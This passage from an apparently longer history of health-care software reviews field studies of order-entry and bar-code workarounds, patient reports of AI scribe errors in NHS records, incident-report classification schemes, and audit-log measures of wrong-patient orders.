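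*The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) describes how a team that included doctors, a nurse and a pharmacist spent 390 hours watching 142 people. The team met 36 times to agree on what counted as an unintended consequence and how to classify each one, and ended with nine types. The same group then telephoned hospitals around the country to ask how much each type mattered there.

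| Type, from most to fewest examples collected | What it covers | Hospitals calling it moderately to very important |
|---|---|---|
| More or new work | Extra data entry, alerts and passwords for clinicians | 72% |
| Workflow | Software steps that do not fit the order in which people work | 88% |
| System demands | Constant upgrades, training and maintenance | 82% |
| Paper persistence | Staff go on printing and writing notes on paper | Not asked |
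| Communication | People assume that what they typed has reached the right person | 84% |
| Emotions | Anger and frustration that put people off using the system well | 80% |
| New kinds of errors | For example, clicking the name next to the right one | 47% |
| Power shifts | Doctors lose autonomy; nurses, IT staff and managers gain it | 36% |
| Dependence on the technology | Work falls apart when the system is down | 83% |

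The rows are ordered by how many examples the researchers collected, which is a poor guide to how often a typical ward meets each problem. The percentages also need some care. The team reached 265 of the 561 hospitals on its list, found that 89 of those had no order entry after all, and interviewed the other 176. Some questions began by telling respondents what the researchers had noticed elsewhere, which invites agreement.

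The low figure for new kinds of errors may reflect who answered the questions. Ash and colleagues asked for whoever knew most about order entry, and usually got someone from the IT department with a clinical background. They suspect that such people may believe in the system, or may not want to discuss errors with a stranger. A third possibility is that these people did not see the errors. The house staff in Philadelphia, who placed the orders themselves, had much more to say about wrong patients and doubled doses, although they were answering different questions.

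Hospitals that had used order entry for many years rated the problems no lower than recent adopters did. This is evidence against the idea that the problems fade with experience, though the survey was taken at a single time and didn't track changes within any hospital.

Respondents' comments on communication are closest to the failure modes in this history. Ash and colleagues call the problem an "illusion of communication". One respondent said that people had started to assume the system had the information, so they stopped telling each other. Another thought that clinicians now talked less face to face. But about half of the comments on this question credited order entry with reducing the number of calls needed to clarify an order. Some of the communication that software replaces, such as working out a colleague's bad handwriting, is no loss.

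### The wristband in the folder

Researchers have seen workarounds most clearly in bar-code checks at the bedside. Nurses are meant to scan at the bedside, using a laptop on a cart, and scanning a packet also records the drug as given. Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, studied this routine in three VA hospitals. One observer watched seven nurses for 21 hours at one hospital before the scanners arrived, and 26 nurses for 60 hours across all three afterwards.

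Every nurse typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. Typing a number opens a record but does not confirm that it belongs to the person in the bed. Some nurses scanned a wristband that someone had stapled into a paper folder with the patient's photograph, or one lying on the table beside the patient. At two hospitals, nurses scanned several patients' drugs in one batch before giving any out.

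The nurses mostly had good reasons. Wristbands scanned less reliably than packets, and some patients had taken theirs off because of swollen limbs. Typing seven digits seemed quicker than pushing a large cart into the room. Nurses did not want to wake sleeping patients. Several said they were protecting another safety check, because patients who were awake asked for things, and the interruption made it harder to spot a wrong order while preparing the drugs.

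The scanners also changed other work. Previously, a doctor could order a drug in gradually falling doses by typing one line, which a pharmacist estimated took less than a minute to check. Once every dose needed its own bar code, the observer watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes turning such an order into 14 separate ones. The software also automatically removed some overdue drugs from the nurses' lists, including a chemotherapy drug that was late because the patient had no working drip. The nurses noticed and gave the drugs, but they had not expected the removals.

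Doctors, meanwhile, became less aware of which drugs nurses were giving. All seven residents in a focus group said they did not routinely look at a patient's drug list in the new system because it took too long. They estimated that they had reviewed each patient's drugs about three times a week when using paper charts at another hospital. That check had depended on charts they could read at a glance, and it lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it.

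*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) combined observation, interviews and override logs from five hospitals. The researchers found 15 types of workaround, such as sticking copies of patients' bar codes to carts, door frames and the rings on nurses' belts. They also found 31 types of cause, including smudged labels, flat batteries, weak wireless signals and wristbands that patients had chewed. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the drugs they charted.

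Given the 31 causes, discipline looks like a weak remedy, since a nurse cannot follow the scanning rule when a label will not scan. The override rate also misses some workarounds. A manager can count overrides because each one leaves an entry, but when a nurse scans a bar code taped to a door frame, the system records a correct scan.

### What patients find in scribe notes

Researchers have studied AI assistants this way much less. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, patients' stories and clinicians' essays. Researchers have rarely watched what doctors do with an AI-drafted note, although use has grown fast. In August 2025, *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs), found that 14% were using an AI scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that about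 40% have used one. The higher figure may partly reflect people who tried a scribe and stopped.

The richest material comes from patients. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* in July 2026. It began the work because people had told its local branches that AI scribes were putting errors in their records. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults in April, and a short open survey collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond.

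The poll is good evidence of what people think of scribes, but it doesn't measure how often scribes are wrong. The stories describe errors, but they come from people who had a reason to write, so they can't show how common errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes, and one of its contributors found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Measured error rates come from tests instead.

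Several contributors noticed mistakes that a professional had missed. One, a health care worker, found a wrong diagnosis in an appointment summary and reported it. The service eventually corrected it and called it a typo, a label that ends the inquiry, as "human error" did in the London screening case. A patient with a communication disability read the AI notes on the NHS app and did not recognise the conversation they described.

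*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives further examples, following a report in the *Guardian*. One patient's test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told of a condition that the test had ruled out. Another scribe replaced a drug's name with a similar one. A third recorded that a doctor had told the patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. In a fourth case, the summary omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine.

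All four are component faults that a clinician's check should have caught, and the stories don't show why it didn't. The doctor may have signed the note without reading it, or may have read all of it and seen nothing odd. The second is quite possible for the missing "null" and the missing prescription, because an omission leaves a fluent text with no visible gap, and the reader has to compare it with their memory of the consultation to catch it. An observer in the room could have seen which happened. A hospital needs to know, because more time for reading would help if doctors are signing unread notes but might do little if they are reading the notes and missing the omissions.

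Another patient's account, in Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), resembles what happened in Spokane. The patient, from Rotherham, typed information into Anima, a triage system that uses AI to summarise what patients enter. The patient says it was clear several times that the GP had not seen the information, and that things were missed. If that is right, it was a lost handoff, and the patient was the sender who believed the message had arrived. But the patient could not see the GP's screen, so the summary may have left out the information, or the GP may have had it on screen and not read it.

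### What people stop doing

The main benefit AI scribes have shown is saving time. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, cite the NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, which found that scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation and increased time in direct contact with the patient by 23.5%. They accept those figures but object that a GP works out what she thinks while writing the note, and that a doctor who no longer writes it may lose that chance to think. Gooch had stopped using his own scribe before they wrote the essay.

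The essay makes a serious argument, written by people who know the job, but it doesn't compare the decisions of doctors who write their notes with those of doctors who edit a draft. The University of Edinburgh reports on a review of 27 articles that raises the same concern, that scribes may cause clinicians to lose some skill and deprive them of chances to learn clinical reasoning. The claim is only that this "may" happen, so the grade for skill loss stays at "argued only". The review also warns that scribes miss what patients convey without words, which is easier to believe because a tool that works from sound alone can't detect a wince.

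Patients may also withhold information when a scribe is in use. In the Healthwatch poll, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, 28% when the subject was mental health and 23% when it was domestic abuse. One contributor, who learned of the scribe only afterwards, said they would otherwise have kept back some of what they told the GP. None of the ten failure modes covers this, because ordinary health records did not capture conversations as they happened. The nearest is displaced conversation, in which software replaces a talk between colleagues, but here the conversation still takes place and the patient leaves things out. The note could accurately record what was said and still mislead the next doctor.

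Unofficial use of chatbots is the most likely AI counterpart to workarounds such as scanning a wristband kept in a folder. Blease, Locher and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, surveyed 1,006 British GPs early that year and found that one in five had used such tools in clinical work. Of the users who gave details, 29% had used them to write documentation after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. Few practices had bought AI tools by then, so much of this use was probably unofficial, though the figures do not separate approved from unapproved use. The survey also relied on GPs admitting to it. Patient records would not reveal it, because text pasted from a chatbot appears under the GP's own name like any other entry, much as a scan of a bar code on a door frame is recorded like any other scan.

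### What only someone in the room can see

One case from Patterson and colleagues shows what observation adds to a computer record. On a short-staffed ward, a new patient arrived with continuing chest pain. A doctor ordered two drugs for immediate use and told nobody, relying on the software to pass the order on. The nurse guessed that an order was coming and checked the bar-code system, which showed nothing because it hid orders until a pharmacist verified them. The nurse then found them in the order-entry system, borrowed one of the drugs from another patient's drawer and gave it to the new patient at once.

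The bar-code system could not record a drug it did not yet display. When the nurse scanned the packet several hours later, the software entered the time of the scan as the time of the dose. Anyone reading the log would conclude that a patient with chest pain had waited hours for treatment, and a nurse on the next shift might have delayed the next dose as a result. Nobody would have filed an incident report either, because the patient came to no harm. The observer saw that the nurse had skipped the pharmacist's check, which was probably the right decision.

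This detail comes from small samples. Patterson's findings rest on 26 nurses and one observer, at hospitals that were willing to let her in. She promised the nurses that nothing they did would be reported to their managers, but they may still have followed the rules more closely while being watched, in which case the true number of shortcuts is higher. The studies were also biased toward finding harm, because Patterson's team looked for negative side effects and Campbell and colleagues set aside the beneficial ones. Neither project could show whether patients were safer with the software than without it, and Patterson's was not designed to. A list of 15 workarounds or 22 error risks can help a hospital decide where to look for problems, but it is a poor guide to how many the hospital will find. Koppel (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, a brief for policymakers, recommends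 that hospitals keep shadowing and interviewing staff for as long as the system is in use.

There is now field evidence of over-reliance on both electronic health records and AI assistants. House staff treated a stock list as dosing advice, and clinicians missed errors in AI scribe notes that their patients caught. The scribe evidence is stronger than the London case, where the reviewer had spotted the errors. It is enough to rate over-reliance as "seen in practice", although it rests on patients' accounts and nobody watched the clinicians at work. It also adds to the evidence for copied errors, since a wrong diagnosis in a summary stays in the record until someone notices it.

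Lost handoffs are well documented for health records, including in the case of the antibiotic stickers. For AI, the evidence is one patient's account from Rotherham and a missing line about migraine medication. Dozens of workarounds are documented for the bar-code scanner, and the unofficial chatbot is probably an example for AI. In Philadelphia, doctors routinely lost track of which patient they were ordering for or skipped past warnings. AI fieldwork has so far found nothing similar, possibly because scribes mostly draft text and do not place orders or show alerts. Agents do place orders, but no comparable fieldwork has studied them on a ward.

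## Incident reports and how they are classified

Hospitals ask their staff to fill in a short form whenever something harms a patient or could have done so. These incident reports come from whole states and countries, whereas a fieldworker can follow only a few dozen nurses. A programme run by ECRI, a US non-profit that studies medical devices and patient safety, has gathered more than 8 million reports. A report is usually a few sentences typed by a busy person, so researchers sort reports into categories and look for patterns. Their findings depend a good deal on who wrote the reports and which categories the researchers had to choose from.

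### From a nurse's form to a database code

An invented case shows how much detail an incident report can leave out. A woman comes into an emergency department with a broken wrist. A doctor orders a single dose of paracetamol, and a nurse gives it at 9:40 p.m. The patient moves to a ward, where another doctor orders paracetamol four times a day, starting at 10. The software lists single doses on one tab and regular drugs on another, so the ward doctor doesn't see the earlier order. It could have warned him about the duplicate, but a hospital committee had switched off that warning for common painkillers because doctors were dismissing it hundreds of times a day. A ward nurse gives the second dose at 10:05. At midnight a colleague notices both doses and files a report: "Patient given paracetamol 1 g twice in 25 minutes. Two orders on chart. Doctor informed, no harm."

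Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, read 485 medication reports from one English hospital. In some, a patient got, or nearly got, two doses close together because doctors had prescribed the same drug as both a regular and a "once only" order.

The nurse who files the report can only include what she knows. She doesn't know that a committee changed the warnings or which tab the ward doctor had open. Even a reporter who was directly involved may not know what the software did. Redwood and colleagues judged that 73 of the 485 reports concerned how staff and the prescribing software worked together. About half of those were about missing electronic signatures, which nurses enter after giving a drug. Some nurses insisted that they had signed and that the software had not registered it.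 It is impossible to tell from the reports who was right. In several cases a colleague saw no signature and gave the drug again, or was about to until the patient or a relative objected.

More detail is lost when the report leaves the ward. According to *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, staff in England and Wales sent reports to their own organisation, which analysed them, removed identifying details and passed them to the national database in batches. The form had coded fields, such as the patient's age and the severity of harm, and three free-text boxes for what happened, why, and how to prevent it. Our nurse picks "extra dose" and "no harm" from the menus and leaves the second and third boxes empty. Because the identifying details have been removed, an analyst who wants to know more cannot contact the nurse. The NHS replaced that database in 2023 with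 a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, according to *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*.

A researcher then has to find the report among thousands of falls and infections. Sparnon and Marella, two analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, searched their state's database in 2012 with a dozen terms, including "ehr", "dropdown", "default" and "mouse", along with the names of software makers. The search returned 8,003 reports. They checked a random fifth by hand, trained a program on the results to sort the rest, and ended with 3,099 reports that involved electronic health records. Their search would have missed the paracetamol report, which contains none of their terms. They acknowledge that a nurse who does not suspect that the software's settings led her to the wrong drug may report only that she chose the wrong drug.

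Even reports of serious harm can omit how the order was made. *Prescribing Errors that Cause Harm* (Rider, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) analysed 811 harmful prescribing errors from the same database. In 36 of them, the prescriber had ordered for the wrong patient. Twenty of those reports did not record whether the order was typed, handwritten or spoken, and 12 of the other 16 involved typed orders.

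### One duplicate order under two schemes

In *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2010) built the most widely used classification from incident reports. They read a quarter of the computer-related incidents from one Australian state, grouped them into categories that seemed natural, and had two people independently code the rest. They identified 32 types of problem, each either machine-related, such as a network failure, or related to human-computer interaction, such as a wrong entry.

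The current version, in the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Classification tool for health service organisations* (2020), has 24 types in four groups. The "availability and infrastructure" group covers power cuts, slow networks and wards with no free computer. The "using" group covers wrong entries, lack of training and interruptions. The third group covers problems with the software itself, including wrong displays, awkward design, poor fit with teamwork and faulty local settings. The last group covers transitions, such as software updates or a hospital that keeps half its records on paper. In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization adopted the scheme as the basis for a technical specification on reporting.

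The paracetamol case fits several of these types. It is a wrong entry or retrieval under "using", because the ward doctor placed an order without looking up the earlier one. It is also a local configuration problem under software, since the tool's own example of that type is decision support that allows a doctor to order a duplicate drug. The two tabs could also count as awkward design. Whether a coder records a human error, a technical fault or both depends on what the coder has been able to find out. A coder who has only the nurse's three sentences can justify only a wrong entry. Coders may assign several types to a report, but Sparnon and Marella found enough detail to do so in only 24% of their reports.

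Sittig and Singh's 2010 paper, *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, presents a model with eight dimensions, which they describe as interdependent and in no particular order. The model works better as a list of questions for an investigator than as a set of categories for sorting incidents.

| Dimension | What it covers | The paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Equipment and programs that run the clinical applications | Worked normally |
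| Clinical content | The text, numbers and images in the applications | Paracetamol was missing from the list of drugs that trigger a duplicate warning |
| Human–computer interface | Everything users see, touch or hear | Single and regular orders sat on separate tabs |
| People | Everyone involved, from developers to patients | The ward doctor did not open the other tab |
| Workflow and communication | The steps needed to get care done | The emergency department did not mention the dose when it handed the patient over |
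| Internal organisation | Policies, procedures and culture | A committee chose fewer warnings over more checks |
| External rules | Regulations from outside | No obvious part |
| Measurement and monitoring | Tracking what the software does, intended or not | Nobody counted double doses after the change |

The right-hand column is much more useful to a hospital than "wrong entry", but almost none of it was in the nurse's report. Filling it in would take the kind of investigation that hospitals rarely do for a double dose of paracetamol.

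A classification scheme also limits what its users can count. *Preliminary Exploration of Main Elements for Systematic Classification Development* (Vuokko, Vakkuri and Palojoki, 2022) describes how a Finnish team sorted 501 reports of technology-induced problems. The team had to add subcategories for trouble with alarms, including alarm fatigue, and for information that was laborious to find. It filed 29 reports under the first and 30 under the second. These two problems are close to ignored warnings and the fragmented view, and under the original headings the team would have counted them only within broader categories.

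### What the main collections attribute to people and to machines

Magrabi's team later applied its classification to two larger sources. In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012) used the database of device problems that manufacturers and hospitals report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT*, Magrabi, Baker and colleagues (2015) analysed every event that a dedicated safety team handled during the NHS's attempt to computerise its records nationally.

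Some other collections start from injured patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, studies "sentinel events", those that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. It identified 120 that involved health software, out of a total that Health Data Management's *Critics Take Joint Commission Sentinel Events Alert to Task* gives as 3,375. National Law Review and Relias Media's *SEA 54* report how the Commission divided the causes. *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims* covers 248 cases from the database of one insurer, CRICO, and ECRI's *Are Medical Liability Claims for EHR-Related Errors Rising?* (2017) describes 66 from another, The Doctors Company. *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports* (Jabin, Pan and Nilsson, 2024) uses reports from hospital staff in several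 Swedish regions.

| Collection | Size | Share with patient harm | Attributed causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state, 2003–05 | 99 incidents | No harm in at least 72% of cases with a recorded outcome | 55% machine, 45% human–computer interaction |
| FDA, 2008–10 | 436 events | 11%, including four deaths | 96% machine, 4% human–computer interaction |
| England, 2005–11 | 850 events | 3%, including three deaths | 92% technical, 8% human |
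| Pennsylvania, 2004–12 | 3,099 reports | 0.5% | 47% wrong input, 18% failure to update data |
| Joint Commission, 2010–13 | 120 events | All, by definition | 33% interface, 24% workflow and communication, 6% hardware or software |
| CRICO claims, 2012–13 | 248 cases | Claims allege harm | Both user- and system-related |
| The Doctors Company claims, 2014–16 | 66 claims | Claims allege harm | 58% user, 50% system (some both) |
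| Sweden, 2016–21 | 90 incidents | 12% | 64% human, 36% technical |

The harm column mostly reflects what each collection accepts. Pennsylvania takes near misses and unsafe conditions, while the Joint Commission's analysis covers only severe outcomes, so the gap between 0.5% and 100% isn't evidence about anyone's software. Pennsylvania's one case of significant harm was a patient with a penicillin allergy who went into shock after getting ampicillin. Staff had written the allergy on some order sheets and typed it into the record, but nobody had linked it to the pharmacy's drug dictionary. The case is a real counterpart to Mr Boyd's uncoded ulcer.

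In the English collection, problems that involved human factors were about four times as likely as technical ones to be associated with patient harm. The abstract gives the figures 25% and 8%, which would make sense if human factors accounted for 25% of the problems in harmful events and 8% of the problems in other events. They are unlikely to be the shares of problems that harmed someone, since only 3% of events did. A likely explanation for the difference is that everyone notices a crashed system and switches to paper, but people can miss a wrong dose on a working screen because it looks like any other dose.

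### Technical faults on paper, interaction failures on the ward

Much of the apparent conflict between the incident files and the Philadelphia fieldwork comes from who writes the reports and what "technical" means. More than nine in ten problems in the FDA and English files were classified as technical, which suggests that the way people used the software was a minor part of the trouble. But the fieldworkers found 22 kinds of error risk in the way Philadelphia's doctors used theirs.

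Engineers at hospitals and manufacturers write most of the reports the FDA receives, according to Sparnon and Marella. Pennsylvania's come from risk managers who collect accounts from nurses and doctors. A nurse knows when she has typed the wrong number, but rarely knows enough to suspect a faulty interface between two programs. Reporting rules add to the difference. In 2012 the FDA required reports on systems that store medical images, but not on order-entry systems. Pennsylvania's hospitals often file network and computer breakdowns as "infrastructure failures", which go to the state health department, not to the database Sparnon and Marella searched.

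Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*, showed the same 12 errors to five clinicians and six IT professionals. One error was a note copied and pasted into the wrong patient's window. The clinicians talked about the number of patients, an unfamiliar system, nurses changing shift and patients who shared a name. The IT professionals pointed to a missing notification, a poor interface and a lack of training. The study was tiny and its participants were recruited through one university, but both groups saw the same events, so the difference must have come from the people judging them.

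The word "technical" also covers more than broken parts. In the FDA collection, 32% of problems concerned software functionality, 28% wrong output or displays, and 16% a computer that was down or too slow. The current classification puts usability and fit with the task under functionality, and one of its examples is a drop-down list in a counterintuitive order. A fieldworker would call that an interaction failure, since the list is not broken. The figures do not show how many of the "machine" problems were of this kind, and some were certainly component faults.

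The "human" label is no more precise. Sparnon and Marella created a category for wrong units, such as a dose in milligrams per kilogram when the prescriber meant milligrams. The San Francisco overdose would fit this category and would be recorded as a doctor's wrong input, with no mention that the form was set to the wrong unit.

An incident's classification can change after the manufacturer investigates it. In *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023) coded 37 incidents from the staff's reports, then again from the manufacturer's findings. The type of problem changed in 22 incidents. In 15, the cause changed between human and technical, or came to include both. In one case, staff thought somebody had sent a summary with another patient's details, but the software had mixed up its message threads. In another, information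 that seemed to be missing had been hidden by a default setting meant to protect privacy.

Swedish rules make manufacturers investigate incidents with their own products, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest in finding the user at fault. Eight cases were reclassified from technical to human causes, but seven were reclassified the other way, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Both groups lacked information, because the staff could not see inside the software and the manufacturer had not been on the ward.

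### What a category leaves out

Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, argues that a better list of categories would not solve this, because any classification has to turn a tangled process into a separate, comparable unit. Jabin identifies four things this makes worse. The article's running example is a duplicate order, so the paracetamol case can stand in for it.

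The tabs, the missing warning and the doctor's order go into different categories, and no category records that the double dose required all three. The report also gives only the date of one night, although the risk began in the spring. Every ward in the hospital has the same settings, but the database lists each double dose as a separate incident, which hides the scale of the problem. Lastly, "use error" becomes a normal explanation for mistakes that the design made likely. A hospital that sees it in its own statistics will probably retrain its doctors and leave the warning off.

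If each of the 273 clinicians in the first review of the lost orders in Spokane had filed a report, a coder could have recorded hundreds of wrong entries, making one faulty list of locations look like widespread carelessness.

Jabin's article makes an argument without new data, but the Swedish comparison gives some support to its point about "use error." I find its point about scale weaker.

The English team did record scale, and found that 23% of its events affected at least ten people or more than one system. Jabin argues that this makes scale a feature of one incident, when it belongs to the system that keeps producing incidents. Linking reports in a database by software version and settings would partly fix that, and Jabin accepts that newer schemes linking related events are an improvement. The missing information about timing is harder to recover, because the person reporting seldom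 knows when the trouble started.

Jabin wants hospitals to keep using categories, which they need to make comparisons. Jabin does not expect much from language models that sort free-text reports, because they may code faster and more consistently but would still use the same categories.

### AI assistants in the reporting system

The FDA's database already contains reports on devices that use AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found them by searching reports up to August 2024 for the names of devices and their makers, then sorted the problems under 27 international codes. A single code covers software problems in both conventional programs and AI systems. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the code whether the model misread a scan or the ordinary program around it failed to display the result. Much as with electronic health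 records in 2012, the database also contains little about AI scribes and chat assistants, because companies mostly sell them as documentation or reference tools and not as medical devices.

The nearest thing to a broad count for AI assistants is a survey ECRI published in August 2026. It had 124 respondents, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents encountered AI scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into the EHR and clinical chat assistants (31% each).

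The survey is small, and people who have had trouble with AI may have been more likely to answer it. The 31% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how many AI outputs are wrong. The most informative figure may be the 35% who could not say whether they had seen a safety problem, because their job is to know about such problems.

ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors through its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that dates from 1972. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which can correct the reporter's first impression. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its incident forms so that staff can mark incidents involving AI. Reviewers who understand AI then help examine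 those incidents, and a separate inbox takes complaints that do not concern safety. MedStar Health also lets staff mark suspected AI problems in its reporting system, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors research centre, calls this "a weak solution" that will not catch much.

His reason is that staff may blame an error on something else. A nurse who acts on a wrong dose in a discharge letter sees a doctor's name at the bottom and may not know that an AI assistant wrote the draft. If she doesn't, she reports the wrong dose without using the flag. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's oversight of AI, makes a similar point about patients, who may not know that AI had any part in their care. The flag, like Pennsylvania's keyword search, depends on someone at the bedside suspecting the software.

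Economou also warns that an AI tool can repeat one error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it. If nobody ticks the flag, the reports will look like unrelated mistakes by different people, as Jabin describes for duplicate orders.

### Why reports cannot give a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of chances to fail, and incident databases provide neither. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that FDA reports cannot show how common any type of event is, because so many events may go unreported. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a 2026 study of a different kind of device, notes that the FDA's database does not record how many devices are in use or how many procedures doctors have done with them.

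Under-reporting is probably severe. Redwood and colleagues planned to collect reports for three months but needed five because fewer came in than they expected, even though the hospital compared well with similar ones for reporting. Pennsylvania's database yielded 36 harmful wrong-patient prescriptions in 12 years, while a study that Rider and colleagues cite found about 14 wrong-patient orders a day in one large hospital system. The two figures measure different things, since most wrong orders presumably hurt nobody, but the gap is still very large. The small share of computer-related incidents in the Australian data (0.2%) and the FDA's (0.1%) reflects how seldom reporters mentioned the software, so it isn't evidence that the software is safe.

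Trends are also hard to interpret, because reports can rise simply because use is growing. Reports about EHRs rose in Pennsylvania as more hospitals bought them. At The Doctors Company, the share of claims with EHR factors rose from 0.9% in 2007–14 to 1.6% in 2014–16, while doctors were also switching from paper. Reports of AI errors will almost certainly rise over the next few years as well, partly because hospital reporting forms now include a box for them. Collecting more reports would not help much, because calculating a rate also requires a count of the opportunities for error. The head of a safety-software company objected that the Joint Commission's analysis covered only 120 events when some databases held more than 40 million, but even 40 million reports would not give a rate without that count.

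Reports are better at showing that a kind of failure happens at all, and the health-record collections document several of the ten failure modes. The wrong-patient orders are cases of wrong selection. In one Pennsylvania report, a handoff was lost when a doctor ordered breathing treatments at 8 a.m. The software could not alert the respiratory therapists and the nurses did not tell them, so the patient missed two doses of each drug. A fragmented view led to an emergency patient receiving an antibiotic twice, because one nurse had recorded it on the computer and the next was looking at the paper sheet. Copied errors appear in the insurers' files. Copying and pre-filled text played a part in 10% of an earlier set of 147 CRICO claims, summarised in the trade magazine PSQH (2014). Redwood and colleagues attribute some duplicate prescriptions to over-reliance, because doctors had expected the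 software to warn them.

For AI assistants, report-based evidence supports only over-reliance, and only weakly. If a wrong output from a scribe or chat assistant reached a patient, it probably got past a clinician who was supposed to check it, but ECRI's survey does not show which tools were involved in those cases or whether anyone had checked the output. The patients' accounts of uncorrected scribe notes remain the better evidence for the over-reliance grade. No published collection of reports yet includes wrong selections, lost handoffs or copied errors by AI assistants, and Duke was still introducing its flag in March 2026.

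## What the software's own logs reveal

Incident databases don't record how many opportunities for error there were. An EHR does, because its audit log records the user, patient and time whenever someone opens a chart, places an order or closes a warning. These records don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, admitting it and taking the time to report it. But the log records only actions. A doctor may cancel an order because it was a mistake or because a new test result made it unnecessary, and the log entry is the same. Researchers therefore look for sequences of actions that people seldom perform unless something went wrong, then ask some of those people what happened.

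### An order that moves to another patient

Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray for Mrs Lane at 10:02, cancels it at 10:04 and orders the same X-ray for Mrs Ford at 10:05. She probably meant it for Mrs Ford all along. Jason Adelman, a doctor now at Columbia University, turned this pattern into a measure called retract-and-reorder. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, a guide from Adelman's group, give the rule. An event counts if all of these things happen:

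1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, that clinician places the order for a different patient.

Dividing the number of events by all the electronic orders in the same period gives a rate.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked how often the pattern marks a mistake by running the search between May and August 2010 and contacting the clinicians soon after each event. Of 223 events, 170 (76%) were orders for the wrong patient. Most of the rest were not mistakes. For example, a doctor might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to order the same thing for the next patient.

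Interviewers in Adelman's group now phone within six hours, before memories fade. They ask what happened and why, without asking anyone to admit an error. Two clinicians then independently classify each answer, counting doubtful cases as false alarms.

By this measure, clinicians at the four hospitals of Montefiore Medical Center in New York placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health-care quality, reports in its review *Measure Worksheet 2723* that one clinician in six placed an order for the wrong patient that year, and one hospital patient in 37 received an order meant for someone else. Five emergency departments at another New York hospital had 163 events per 100,000 orders, nearly three times the Montefiore rate, though that figure includes false alarms.

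The interviews also changed the explanation for these errors. Earlier focus groups and surveys had led researchers to blame misplaced clicks, where a doctor selects the name next to the right one. According to Spector and colleagues, such slips accounted for only 10.6% of the confirmed errors, and interruptions for 80.6%. The invented doctor who ordered Mr Boyd's blood thinner after a phone call is therefore more typical than one who misreads an alphabetical list. Spacing out the names on a hospital's screens would address the smaller cause. However, the interviews covered only people who caught their own mistake within minutes, and mistakes that nobody catches may have a different mix of causes.

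### Ten thousand events and six reports

In AHRQ's *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, Adelman compares two ways of counting wrong-patient orders at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system. Staff voluntarily reported about six a year, while the automated measure found 10,000 in one year. Even if a quarter of those were false alarms, the log contained more than a thousand errors for every one reported.

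The comparison is a little unfair to the staff, because few people would file an incident report about an order that existed for two minutes and hurt nobody. Underreporting is still a serious problem for anyone who uses reports to decide which hazards matter, since six reported cases a year would put wrong-patient orders near the bottom of most lists.

Retract-and-reorder also has a large blind spot. It would have missed Mr Boyd's blood thinner, because the doctor never noticed her mistake and so never cancelled the order. It also misses orders that a pharmacist queries and cancels, and orders that the doctor cancels after 11 minutes. A member of the committee that reviewed the measure for NQF objected that it counts only errors that people caught, and that the link between these and the errors that reach patients is unclear.

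Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to measure that link. Among 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation in 2019, they found 148 errors that the clinician had caught and three that had led to radiation for the wrong person, or about 50 caught for each one that got through. The three came from a state reporting system, so the true number may be higher. Wrong scans may also be easier to catch than wrong tablets, because a technician meets the patient and can ask why they are there, while tablets are given with less discussion.

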